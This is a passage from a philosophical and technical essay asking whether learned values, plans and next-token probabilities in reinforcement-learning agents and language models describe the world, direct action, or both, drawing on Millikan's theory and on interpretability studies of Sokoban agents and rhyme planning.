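| Q-learning | Left lever is worth 10 | Nine more presses | Nine more presses |
| Successor representation | Left lever leads to one visit to food; food is worth 10 | Switches at once | Nine more presses |
| Model-based | Left lever gives food; food is worth 10 | Switches at once | Switches once it corrects its model |

The successor representation stores expected outcomes separately from their worth, but those expectations depend on what the agent usually does, so its past goals affect what it predicts. Suppose a room contains both levers, and the agent has always pressed the one for food. It expects entering the room to lead to one visit to food and none to water. If food becomes worthless, it calculates that the room is worth nothing, although it could press the other lever and get water worth 4. A model-based agent would work this out.

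In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjust better when rewards change than when the routes to those rewards change. We would expect this if people use something like the successor representation, probably alongside a fuller model.

### The case for reading values as descriptions

When food became worthless, the agent's stored value of 10 was wrong, because the expected reward for pressing the left lever was now 0. Learning corrected the number to fit the rewards, as a detective corrects an inventory to fit the basket. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* describes model-free learners this way, with a single estimate that represents the reward expected from a behaviour and a prediction error that indicates that the estimate is inaccurate.

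A value can also be accurate when the agent doesn't act on it. Most Q-learning agents occasionally try an action with a lower value, in case it has become better. If an agent that values the left lever at 10 and the right lever at 4 presses the right one, it has disobeyed any command to press left, but its estimate for the left lever may still be correct.

Shea discusses a simple system that computes how likely each available action is to bring a reward, and finds directive content only in its outputs, which trigger an action. We can treat the Q-learning agent similarly. The values 10 and 4 describe the reward from each lever, a separate step compares them, and only the result directs the agent to press left.

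The agent uses its values to learn as well as to choose. In the example with the door, the lever's value raised the value of going through the door. Learning depends on the actual size of the values, whereas choosing depends only on which value is higher. If someone added 100 to every stored value, the agent would make the same choices at first, but every value would be false, and learning would start to correct them. This use in learning is some evidence of a separate description, though it falls well short of Bauer's test, in which an animal retrieves a fact and uses it as a premise.

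### The case for reading them as directives

In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin asks whether some states of AI systems could be like experiences that feel good or bad. One candidate is the action values produced by a DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games by Q-learning. Butlin thinks these are "more like feelings of motivation", because they come at the end of evaluating actions and aren't inputs to further thought. This gives the values a role in directing action but doesn't settle their content, since Butlin deliberately avoids choosing between the view that good feelings represent something as good and the view that they command more of it.

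The comparison with motivation fits best after training. Engineers often stop a network's learning before they put it to use, and from then on its values affect only its choices. If food then became worthless, the value of 10 would stay false forever, and the agent would keep pressing the left lever. On Millikan's theory, the value would still describe the world, because its content depends on how the network came to have it. There is less reason to call it a description if all that matters is what the network's parts do now.

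A directive reading also has to explain the lower value, because the right lever's 4 doesn't get the agent to press right while the left lever's value is 10. The two values might direct the agent only when taken together, with the content "press left". Alternatively, each value could be a directive with its own strength, and the agent follows the stronger one. Shea suggests that desires of different strengths help people choose between goals in much this way. Both readings fit the agent's choices, but neither explains why the exact amounts matter for learning.

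### Both, or something else?

Some philosophers describe values in terms very close to Millikan's. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports converging evidence for a view that Chandra Sripada calls valuationism, on which minds contain simple representations that both index expected value and steer behaviour. The philosopher Julia Haas argues that minds represent facts as better or worse in addition to describing them. If evaluating differs from describing, an action value might be neither a plain fact nor a command.

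De Font-Reaulx's own view is more descriptive. It treats rewards as evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", that the mind tries to estimate, much as light on the retina is evidence about how far away something is. Someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even though they have received no new reward. Ordinary Q-learning can't revise a value this way. But de Font-Reaulx defines basic value as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. Even on this view, then, describing and directing are closely linked, because what the mind describes is defined partly by its effect on what we do.

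For Q-learning, the descriptive reading is better supported, because the values can be false, learning corrects them, and a separate step turns them into a choice. On Millikan's theory they may also be directives, since training keeps them partly for the choices they produce. But even if they only describe, they don't belong to a world model, because unlike facts about where a lever leads, they can become false just because the agent's goal changes. The value of 10 became false when food lost its worth, although both levers worked as before.

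A state can combine facts and goals in two ways. It can describe and direct at once, as Millikan thinks a hen's call does. Or it can describe how well something serves a particular goal, as a guidebook does when it ranks beaches for surfers. The ranking doesn't direct anyone to go surfing, but a family looking for calm water can't work out from it how high the waves are. An action value at least describes how well an action serves a goal, whether or not it also directs action.

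### What does a prediction error mean?

After the first press that brings worthless food, the prediction error is 0 − 10 = −10. This error can naturally be read both as a description of the agent's estimate, "10 too high", and as a directive to lower it. The learning rule always adds a tenth of the error to the estimate, which here lowers it from 10 to 9, so the signal is tightly linked to one response, as we would expect of a single state that both describes and directs.

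In *Shannon + Friston = Content*, Figdor rejects Shea's earlier proposal that prediction errors are representations and instead treats them as evaluations, which a system uses to adjust itself and which have their own standards of success. This view rightly emphasizes that the signal serves to produce a correction, but a prediction error can also be mistaken. If food worth 10 arrives as usual but a faulty sensor misses it, the error is −10 when it should be 0, and the agent lowers an estimate that was correct. This is much like a beaver diving at a false alarm, so it is reasonable to count the signal as a representation.

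### Learning without stored values

Many reinforcement learners don't store action values. Policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to fine-tune language models, directly adjust how likely the agent is to take each action. An action becomes more likely if it leads to more reward than usual and less likely if it leads to less.

Some researchers prefer these methods as models of animal behaviour because they seem to do without values. Fox and Loewenstein reply that the agent still needs values to learn. To decide how much to strengthen an action, it has to measure how successful the action was, for example by adding up the reward that followed. It then discards the result, whereas a Q-learning agent keeps an estimate and uses it to choose actions.

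What a policy-gradient agent learns is less like a description than a Q-learning agent's values are. Suppose a policy-gradient agent has learned to press the left lever with a probability of 0.99. This number isn't an estimate of any reward. If food and water were both worth ten times as much, the agent could end up with the same probability, whereas a Q-learning agent's values would be ten times as high. On Millikan's theory, the state behind the 0.99 could still describe the left lever as the better one, because training strengthened it only when pressing left brought more reward. The number is also an accurate prediction of what the agent will do, but only because it makes the agent do it.

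## Can one state both predict an action and cause it?

A human intention may predict an action by causing it, as an agent's learned probability of pressing a lever does. Millikan argues that intentions are pushmi-pullyu states because a separate belief about the same action would be redundant. Suppose a man's brain already represents that he is definitely going to drive to the coast on Friday. The representation's job is to guide his actions, but he also needs the information when a friend asks to borrow his car. Storing it again as a belief would waste space and require extra machinery, so Millikan expects that the brain evolved to use the first representation as a fact too.

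Alarm calls and food calls make behaviour depend on the state of the world, whereas an intention makes the expected future depend on a person's goals. If the man decides on the mountains instead, he expects a different Friday even though nothing around him has changed. His intention also describes and directs the same thing, the drive, which the hen's call does not.

This makes it harder to show that an intention has descriptive content, because on Shea's criterion a command doesn't become a description just because it is carried out. The man's intention has descriptive content because he also relies on it when he tells his friend that the car won't be free. So if a state causes an action, we need to ask whether anything else in the system uses it as a sign of what will happen.

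### Intending without expecting to succeed

Millikan relies on the common assumption that people can't sincerely intend to do something unless they believe they will do it. Donald Davidson's *Intending* (1978) gives a well-known counterexample. A man presses hard as he writes to make ten carbon copies. He has no confidence that all ten will be legible, but if they are, he has made them intentionally.

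One reply is that the man intends only to press hard, or to try for ten copies, and he believes he will do that. This fits Millikan's argument, which is about a future the person treats as settled. The man can plan around pressing hard, perhaps by putting something firm under the paper, but he shouldn't promise anyone the tenth copy. However, the reply leaves out the goal of ten legible copies, which guides him even though he doesn't treat it as a fact. If he checked and found the tenth copy faint, he would press harder.

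Millikan could also say that exceptions don't matter much. She thinks that if intentions are pushmi-pullyu states, their double nature is a fact about biology rather than part of the concept of intending, and biological things can fail to do what they are for. But nothing seems to have gone wrong in the man making copies. More plausibly, settled intentions both describe and direct, while an intention with doubtful prospects only directs, and the person separately estimates how likely it is to succeed.

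### Preferences written as predictions

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, connects prediction and action much more widely. It belongs to a family of theories called predictive processing, which hold that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce any mismatch between the prediction and the input. The brain can do this by changing the prediction or by acting to make the prediction come true.

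Movement is the clearest case. To raise an arm, the brain predicts how the raised arm will feel. The arm is still down, so the prediction is wrong. If the brain gives more weight to sensory input, it revises the prediction, but if it gives more weight to the prediction, the muscles move the arm until it feels as predicted. The same content therefore both describes the movement and directs it, as Millikan says of intentions.

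Choosing between plans takes more mathematics. The theory gives each possible course of action, or policy, a score called its expected free energy, and favours policies with low scores. One standard form is:

G(π) = −E[ln P(o | C)] − E[ln Q(s | o, π) − ln Q(s | π)]

Here π is a policy, o is what the agent would observe, and s is the state of the world that produces those observations. Q stands for the agent's beliefs about what would happen under the policy, and E is an average weighted by those beliefs. P(o | C) expresses the agent's preferences, C, as probabilities, so the agent "expects" the observations it wants. The first term is large if the policy would probably lead to unwanted observations. The second subtracts the information the agent would gain about the world, which gives the agent a reason to explore.

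For example, suppose an animal can go left, where it has a 90% chance of finding food, or right, where the chance is 20%. Its preferences give food a probability of 0.95 and no food a probability of 0.05, and neither path would teach it anything. Since −ln 0.95 is about 0.05 and −ln 0.05 is about 3.00, the score G is about 0.35 for going left (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00) and about 2.41 for going right (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 3.00). In a common version of the theory, a policy's probability is proportional to e^(−G), which here gives going left a probability of about 0.89. That number is supposed to be the animal's belief about what it will do, and it also determines what the animal does.

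In *Beyond Desire?* (2020), the philosopher Andy Clark argues that desires are webs of prior "beliefs" that shape predictions, some of which bring about actions, so a single construct plays the role of both belief and desire. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) call predictive processing "anti-Humean" for this reason, since followers of David Hume hold that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire.

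Critics often start with the "dark room" problem. An animal that only wanted to avoid surprises could sit in a dark room until it starved. The usual answer is that animals expect to be fed, so an empty stomach surprises them. Colin Klein argued in *What Do Predictive Coders Want?* (2018) that the proposed solutions either don't fit the evidence or would take too much computation. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press allow that the principle of avoiding surprise could unify cognitive science with the rest of natural science, but think it leaves key elements of cognition and behaviour unexplained.

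In the formula above, active inference seems to rename desire rather than abolish it. An animal on the right-hand path believes it has a 20% chance of food, but the probability that encodes its preference for food is still 0.95. Evidence about the path should change only the first number, and getting ill from the food should lower only the second. Both are probabilities, but they have different places in the formula and change for different reasons, as beliefs and desires do. Clark's single construct fits much better with the prediction that moves an arm, because that one state both predicts the movement and causes it.

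### Plans in a box-pushing agent

Some artificial networks also form something like intentions. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game without an explicit world model. It played on an 8×8 grid with four boxes and four targets.

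In each of its three layers, the agent's network keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from these numbers whether the agent would step onto the square later in the game, and from which direction, and whether it would later push a box off the square, and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so they were probably extracting the agent's plan from the numbers rather than computing a solution to the puzzle.

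When the probes' predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the agent first formed an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The network runs three rounds of computation before each move. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, the probes' predictions improved over the 15 extra rounds.

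To test whether the plan also caused the agent's moves, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then changed the numbers at a few squares, adding the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and its pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often this made the agent solve the level by the long route, compared with adding random patterns of a similar size.

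| Layer changed | Agent's own route | Random patterns | Route of a box | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plan therefore directs the agent. For it to be a forecast as well, the network would have to use it as one.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a follow-up study of another Sokoban agent with the same design, gives a possible example. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) could read the agent's plan without probes because certain sets of numbers in the network, which they call path channels, each stand for moving in one direction. When they erased what 59 of these channels had carried over from the previous step, the agent's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

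This network also estimates how much reward the agent will collect in the rest of the level. The agent loses 0.1 reward for each step, so a good estimate depends on how many steps are left. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably makes this estimate by counting the active squares in the path channels, though they don't report testing this. If so, the network uses the plan both to choose moves and to predict how long the level will take, much as the man relies on his intention when he turns down his friend. One could test this by inserting a longer route into the plan and checking whether the estimate fell before the agent moved.

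Even then, not everything in the path channels would be an intention. When two routes are equally good, the network at first represents both, and connections between the channels then let the slightly stronger representation suppress the other. The agent can't follow both routes, so while both are represented, the activations are more like options under consideration. They become a plan, and a reliable guide to what the agent will do, only after one has suppressed the other.

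The follow-up also shows why prediction and control need separate tests. Changing the path channels for the agent's own movement made it take a chosen alternative action 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for changing the patterns that earlier probes had found. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents the Sokoban network and the research question, but not Bush and colleagues' results. The AI agents rediscovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 main findings, but they too were better at finding activations that predict moves than at changing them to control the moves.

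### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked whether the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku still chooses its rhymes in advance. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They then broke down the model's activity into features, which are patterns that tend to respond to one recognisable thing. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

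When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to write a different line ending in "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" earlier in the line, which sets up the comparison. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

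*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, describes this as representing a goal state ahead of time and using it to shape the words in between. Three studies from 2026 suggest that this description doesn't apply equally to every model.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models. They calculated the average difference in a model's activations between lines that ended in one rhyme and lines that ended in another, and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. In one case, the second line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also removed the first line and the final word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the gap. The model chose a word with the planned rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line had been leading towards that rhyme. They concluded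 that all the models plan to some extent.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter definition, under which a model plans only if it has a state that both causes a later word and shapes the text before it to suit that word. Steering the larger Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme often changed the final word, but the new rhyme was no easier to reach from the line written under steering than from the original line. The models seemed to represent the final sound without shaping the rest of the line to fit it. They planned better over short distances. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant", and the largest model usually chose "an" with the help of features for "accountant".

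*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested most directly whether a state that predicts an action also causes it. In the largest models of all three families tested, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In every other model it had almost no effect, although replacing the activations at the last word of the first line usually had one.

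In most of these models, the information at the line break predicts the rhyme but doesn't cause it, like the copied signal in Calcott and colleagues' simple organism. It isn't an intention, and there is no evidence that the models use it as a forecast.

When a poem's first line ends in "fright", the state at that word records the sound, and the model later uses it to rhyme the next line. This state looks more like a hen's call than a human intention, because it describes the line already written and also directs the line to come. That suggests caution about Maar and colleagues' results, since most of their models responded strongly only when the researchers changed this state. They may have changed the model's record of the first line rather than a plan for the second.

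Claude's "rabbit" features are a better candidate for an intention, because they represent a word that hasn't appeared yet. Claude uses them to choose "like", but that doesn't settle whether they also describe the future, because choosing "like" is just a step towards writing "rabbit". It would be stronger evidence if Claude also used them for some other purpose, such as avoiding "rabbit" earlier in the line to prevent repetition.

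### Is a next-word probability a prediction or an act?

At each step, a language model outputs a list of probabilities for the next token. During its first stage of training, the model learns from text that someone else wrote, and its probabilities have no effect on that text. Suppose the model gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.6 and "habit" 0.3, and the next token turns out to be "habit". Training then raises the probability of "habit" in similar contexts. The probability changes to fit the text, so at this stage it is a prediction.

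Predicting the next word well can involve predicting later ones. A comment quoted in a LessWrong post, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, gives the example of answering a question about who studies the stars. To predict "An" rather than "A", the model has to predict that "astronomer" will follow. A model could likewise represent "rabbit" early in a line as a forecast of someone else's plan, because a poet who had written the first line would probably be planning to use that word.

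When people use the model to write, a separate program picks a token according to the model's probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model continues from there. There is no longer an independent text for the 0.6 to match. If the program draws tokens at exactly the model's probabilities, "rabbit" will appear 60% of the time because the model gave it 0.6, so the number is now accurate in the way an intention is when someone carries it out.

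But whether the number predicts what the model will write depends on the program that picks the tokens. If the program always takes the most probable token, "rabbit" appears every time. Another common setting squares the probabilities and rescales them, which gives "rabbit" about 78%, "habit" 20% and everything else 2%. The model assigns "rabbit" the same 0.6 in all three cases, so that number can't be a reliable description of what the model will write. It still describes how such texts usually continue, which is what training fitted it to do.

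On Millikan's theory, feeding the output back doesn't by itself turn a prediction into a directive. In the first stage of training, the words that the 0.6 caused the model to write had no effect on whether training kept it. This is like giving the detective's inventory to a shopper, who then uses it to choose what to buy, although the detective didn't write it for that purpose.

Further training can give the same probability a new function. If developers let the model write whole poems and reward the good ones, training adjusts the probability of each word according to the rewards that follow. The probability of "rabbit" might then rise because lines that end in "rabbit" earn more reward, even if human poets rarely use the word. The probability is then a directive, and it describes human writing less accurately than before.

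This difference may also affect how much models plan. Hanna and Ameisen point out that in the first stage of training, the next word always comes from existing text. A model that fails to predict "an" still sees "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. They suggest that training a model on its own output would more strongly favor preparing for later words. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models trained further to follow instructions, but this is only weak support, because those models were also better at rhyming and the training may have changed them in other ways.

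An experiment could help show whether a planned rhyme is a forecast or an intention. After the "rabbit" features appear, researchers could replace the model's next few words with "His hunger was a powerful", which leads more naturally to "habit". If the features are only a forecast, they should fade, because the new words are evidence that the forecast was wrong. If they work like an intention, the model should bring the line back to "rabbit" where it can, perhaps by adding a few words. Running the test on the same model before and after reward training would show whether learning from its own output makes it more likely to return to the planned rhyme.

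## When must a trained agent separate its knowledge from its goals?

Animals may have come to represent facts separately from goals because the same facts served many needs. Training an agent to pursue many goals could have a similar effect, and a theorem covers part of this. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a wide range of multi-step goals must have a predictive model of its environment. Anyone who gives the agent goals and watches what it chooses can recover the model. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent learned or how it works inside.

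### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. It has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other. The chance that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent's input is its goal and everything that has happened so far, and it always responds to the same input in the same way.

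A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent's maximum failure rate, δ, limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2 and the best agent would achieve a goal half of the time, this agent has to achieve it at least 40% of the time. It has to meet this standard for every goal up to depth n.

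Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. The theorem limits the error as follows:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The limit on error gets tighter as the goals get deeper and the agent gets better. If the goals are deep enough, even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model. But when an event's probability P is very small, the error can still be large compared with P, so an agent can meet the standard without learning about rare events.

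### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose that pulling a lever delivers food 35% of the time, and an observer wants to work this out from the agent's choices. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Turn left first, then pull the lever ten times and get food at most k times.
- Turn right first, then pull the lever ten times and get food more than k times.

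The first turn commits the agent to one option. The observer asks for this turn with different values of k.

| k | Chance of food at most k times | Chance of food more than k times | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 91% | Right |
| 2 | 26% | 74% | Right |
| 3 | 51% | 49% | Left |
| 4 | 75% | 25% | Left |

The best agent switches from right to left when k reaches 3, so the observer estimates the probability as 3/10, or 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 would have to turn right at k = 2 and left at k = 4, but it could turn either way at k = 3 because the two chances are so close, so the observer would estimate the probability as 0.3 or 0.4.

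This goal has a depth of 21, with one sub-goal for the first turn and two for each pull. The formula allows an error of up to about 0.17, so the estimate here is more accurate than the theorem guarantees. With 1,000 pulls, the limit would be about 0.017. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of this procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents had learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of experience. For the deepest goals, the average error fell from 0.155 with the least experience to 0.031 with the most. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the procedure still worked well on average. These agents chose their actions using an explicit model, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from choices,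 but not that agents without an explicit model develop one.

### Why one-step agents escape

The theorem doesn't cover agents that only have to achieve goals on the next step. If the left lever delivers food 35% of the time and the right lever 20%, an agent that wants food from its next action should pull the left lever. It should do the same if the figures are 90% and 80%, so it only needs to know which action is better, not how likely either is to work.

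Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect one-step agent's choices don't limit how likely any given effect of an action could be. This is because any set of choices would be perfect in an environment where all actions have the same effects, whatever those effects are. A one-step agent might still have a world model, but it doesn't need one. A multi-step goal can make the exact probability matter, because the agent may have to compare the chance of one success with the chance of several failures in a row.

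### Is the model a separate state?

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses this model to plan. The distinction matters because people use "world model" loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), even a policy for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing one.

An agent could be just an enormous table that lists an action for every combination of history and goal. If the entries are good enough, the theorem applies, and an observer can recover the lever's 35% from the point where the entries switch from "right" to "left". But the agent doesn't store that figure anywhere, so if the lever broke, every entry that depended on it would need a separate correction. The animal with 100 fixed links between places, needs and directions is a small version of this agent. An observer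 could draw a map from its links, but the animal couldn't use that map to find salt.

A real network would soon run out of space for such a table, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes (2026) notes in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. Limited storage therefore favors storing each fact once and computing actions from those facts. This is a good argument for storing facts separately from goals, but it depends on a storage limit, which the theorem doesn't assume.

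The theorem explains even less about separate goals, because it assumes that the agent receives its goal as an input. The goal therefore starts out separate from the agent's knowledge, even if the network later combines the two. The observer also has to know the goal to recover the agent's model from its policy. If an agent keeps pulling a lever and we don't know what it wants, we can't tell whether it expects food or water. Richens and colleagues describe their result as completing a set of three methods. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model, and their method derives a model from a policy and a goal. Each method needs two of these to find the third, so none can divide a policy into knowledge and goals without further information.

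### Do the goals ask for too much?

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, if their failure rate is below ½. The limit is needed because an agent that chose between the two options by tossing a coin would always do at least half as well as the best agent, and we could learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, each offering a choice between only two sequences, are enough.

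A further extension covers agents that can't see which state they are in. Even if every state looks the same to it, a sufficiently good agent's choices still reveal how the environment works. Cifuentes explains that the agent can move at random after its first choice, because it has unlimited time and will eventually make all the attempts it needs, so it only has to know which option is more likely to succeed. The result might fail if slow success counted for less, or if the goals concerned what the agent observed rather than the true states.

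The goals in the proof come close to requiring the agent to report a probability directly, and few developers train agents on goals like these. This weakens the theorem as an account of why ordinary training would produce world models. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) call this class of goals unnatural and ask what an agent must know to maximise a single ordinary reward.

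### One reward, or many

An agent trained on one fixed reward needs to know much less about its environment. Harwood and colleagues prove that if all possible environments with n states and m actions are equally likely beforehand, the best policy for a single reward carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full model has 1,900 independent probabilities. The policy needs only enough information to pick one of the five actions in each state.

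Such an agent can succeed with 20 entries of the form "here, do this". Training keeps each entry because its action led to reward in that situation, so on Millikan's theory an entry could be a pushmi-pullyu representation, although Ward might call it a trigger. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how the agent stores the information, and an agent with one reward may still learn more than it needs.

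One reward can also cover many different problems. Every Sokoban level has the same aim, but the boxes and walls are in different places, so the agent that Bush and colleagues studied couldn't memorise one move for each square. It learned to form plans even though its goal never changed.

Adding rewards makes action values more informative too. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, values depend on the distance to the exit, so they can't distinguish two squares equally far from it. A second reward elsewhere in the maze may give those squares different values.

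In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) prove how many goals are enough to recover a unique model from exact action values when the rewards are known. If the outcome of each action is certain, one goal is enough for almost any choice of rewards, although simple rewards like the maze's can be exceptions. If outcomes are uncertain, each goal gives one equation about the unknown probabilities, so an environment with 20 states generally requires 20 goals.

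They also developed a method called P-learning, which starts with a guess about where actions lead and adjusts it until it fits the agent's values. In a small grid world called FourRooms, the method recovered an almost perfect model from one goal when each move had a certain outcome, from four goals in a windy version, and from 20 in a version with teleporting.

In one experiment, the researchers trained an agent to move the fingertip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions, then recovered a model of the arm from the agent's values. New policies trained entirely inside this model came close to the best possible performance at reaching a target speed, although the original agent had trained only on positions. In another task, driving a car up a hill, an agent trained on positions and one trained on speeds yielded nearly identical models.

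With so few goals, more than one model could fit the arm's values, so some of the accuracy may have come from P-learning itself. But agents that performed better also yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98, which suggests that much of the information was in the agents. To use the model to pursue a speed, the researchers had to extract it and train a new policy. The agent couldn't use it that way itself, much as Papineau's primate can't shake a tree to arm itself.

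### Do more tasks make representations more separable?

Experiments on classification measure separability inside the network more directly. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) gave networks noisy, scrambled measurements of a hidden point. The network had to decide which side of each of several lines the point was on, answering for all the lines at once. The researchers then trained a linear decoder to read the point's coordinates from the network's activations, using points from three quarters of the space, and tested it on points from the remaining quarter.

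For points with two coordinates, the decoder explained 96% of the variation in the unseen quarter, almost as much as when it had trained on all four quarters. With more coordinates, decoding worked poorly with fewer tasks than coordinates and improved once there were at least as many. In transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, the directions representing different coordinates became perpendicular as soon as there were as many tasks as coordinates. In recurrent networks, this took many more tasks. Noise helped, because a network that has to estimate its chance of being right must represent how far the point is from each line.

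Other studies support the link between separate representations and the number of tasks. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) found that separate representations emerged naturally when networks learned several tasks. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) varied the number of tasks from one to 30, and three of the five networks trained on 20 tasks solved them perfectly.

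These experiments show networks separating facts from one another, not from goals. A classifier has no goal to mix with the point's position. Vafidis and colleagues stress that the tasks must constrain the representation simultaneously, although they report that learning the tasks in alternation also works. They think this explains why networks that do one task at a time, depending on context, usually don't separate the facts. Many agents pursue one goal at a time, so adding goals may help them less than adding tasks helped these classifiers.

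Experiments with agents give further reasons for caution. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents trained on more varied goal features went on to pursue more goals. This change in behaviour could happen without a separate store of facts. *AnyGoal* (2026) found that models that had learned to predict the results of actions often failed when a new goal combined familiar states and actions in new ways. One reason is that a model can learn shortcuts from the behaviour it trains on. If every driver in the training data brakes at a red light, a model could predict from the light alone that the car will stop, and would be wrong about a driver who accelerates.

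### Which training favours separate states?

Training should favour undivided states when the goal never changes, each situation calls for one action, and there are few enough situations to learn one by one. It should favour separate facts when many goals depend on the same facts and the network can't store an answer for every combination. Letcher and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues on environments where a model is exponentially simpler to represent than the optimal action values. But as with animals, a separate model saves nothing if the right actions follow no pattern.

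An agent can represent facts separately without having a separate state for its goal. If it always looks for food but is put in new mazes, it needs a map of each maze, but its goal can be built into the way it uses the map. It needs a state that represents the goal only if the goal varies and isn't constantly supplied by the agent's input.

The timing of the goal may matter as much as the number of goals. If an agent sees where an object is and only later learns whether to approach or avoid it, the agent has to remember the object's position in a form that serves either goal. If it always learns the goal first, it can turn the position into a movement right away and forget the position. Developers who want an agent to keep its knowledge separate from its goals could therefore reveal goals late. They could also include training data with actions that don't serve the current goal.

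To test these predictions, researchers could train agents on one, five or 20 goals in the same environment, with the same total amount of experience. The agent trained on one goal would then need some practice with the others, so that it had behaviour to correct later. Next, researchers could change what one lever delivers, let each agent relearn while pursuing a single goal, and test it on other goals that involve the lever. An agent that stores the lever's effect only once should correct its behaviour for all of them, while an agent with a separate answer for each goal should keep acting as if the lever hadn't changed.

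## What have experiments found inside trained networks?

Training on many goals should encourage a network to store facts separately from goals, but to find out whether it has, researchers have to change something inside the network. Suppose a delivery robot slows down on wet floors and also messages the cleaners about them. If its network represents "the floor is wet" separately from "slow down", researchers should be able to make two different changes:

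- They could make the network treat a dry floor as wet. The robot would message the cleaners, but it wouldn't slow down if someone had told it to keep a constant speed.
- They could make the robot slow down on a dry floor without messaging the cleaners.

If the network has only an undivided state, such as "wet floor, slow down", changing what it treats as true should also change what it is disposed to do, and vice versa.

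Without the order to keep a constant speed, a robot that mistook a dry floor for a wet one would slow down whether or not its states were divided, because facts normally affect behaviour. So the test needs either a second use for the fact or a situation in which the robot should respond to the fact differently.

### Probing, steering and poor probes

Probes, the simple classifiers used on the Sokoban agent, can show that a network's activations contain some information, such as whether the floor is wet, but not that the network uses it. Steering means adding or removing a pattern in the activations while the network runs and seeing what changes. This shows that the pattern can affect behaviour, though a large change to the activations may also put the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

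Both methods can make separate states look like one. To find a pattern for steering, researchers often subtract a network's average activations in one set of cases from its average in another. If they compared wet floors with dry ones, the difference would probably include both "wet" and "slow down", because the robot slows down on wet floors. Adding this pattern would change the robot's messages and speed together, even if the network stored "wet" and "slow down" separately. A better comparison would include wet floors where the robot kept its speed and dry floors where it slowed down.

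A probe can also miss information that is there. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability*, for example, that the retina's output contains enough information to identify an object, but a linear classifier can't extract it until the brain has processed the signal further.

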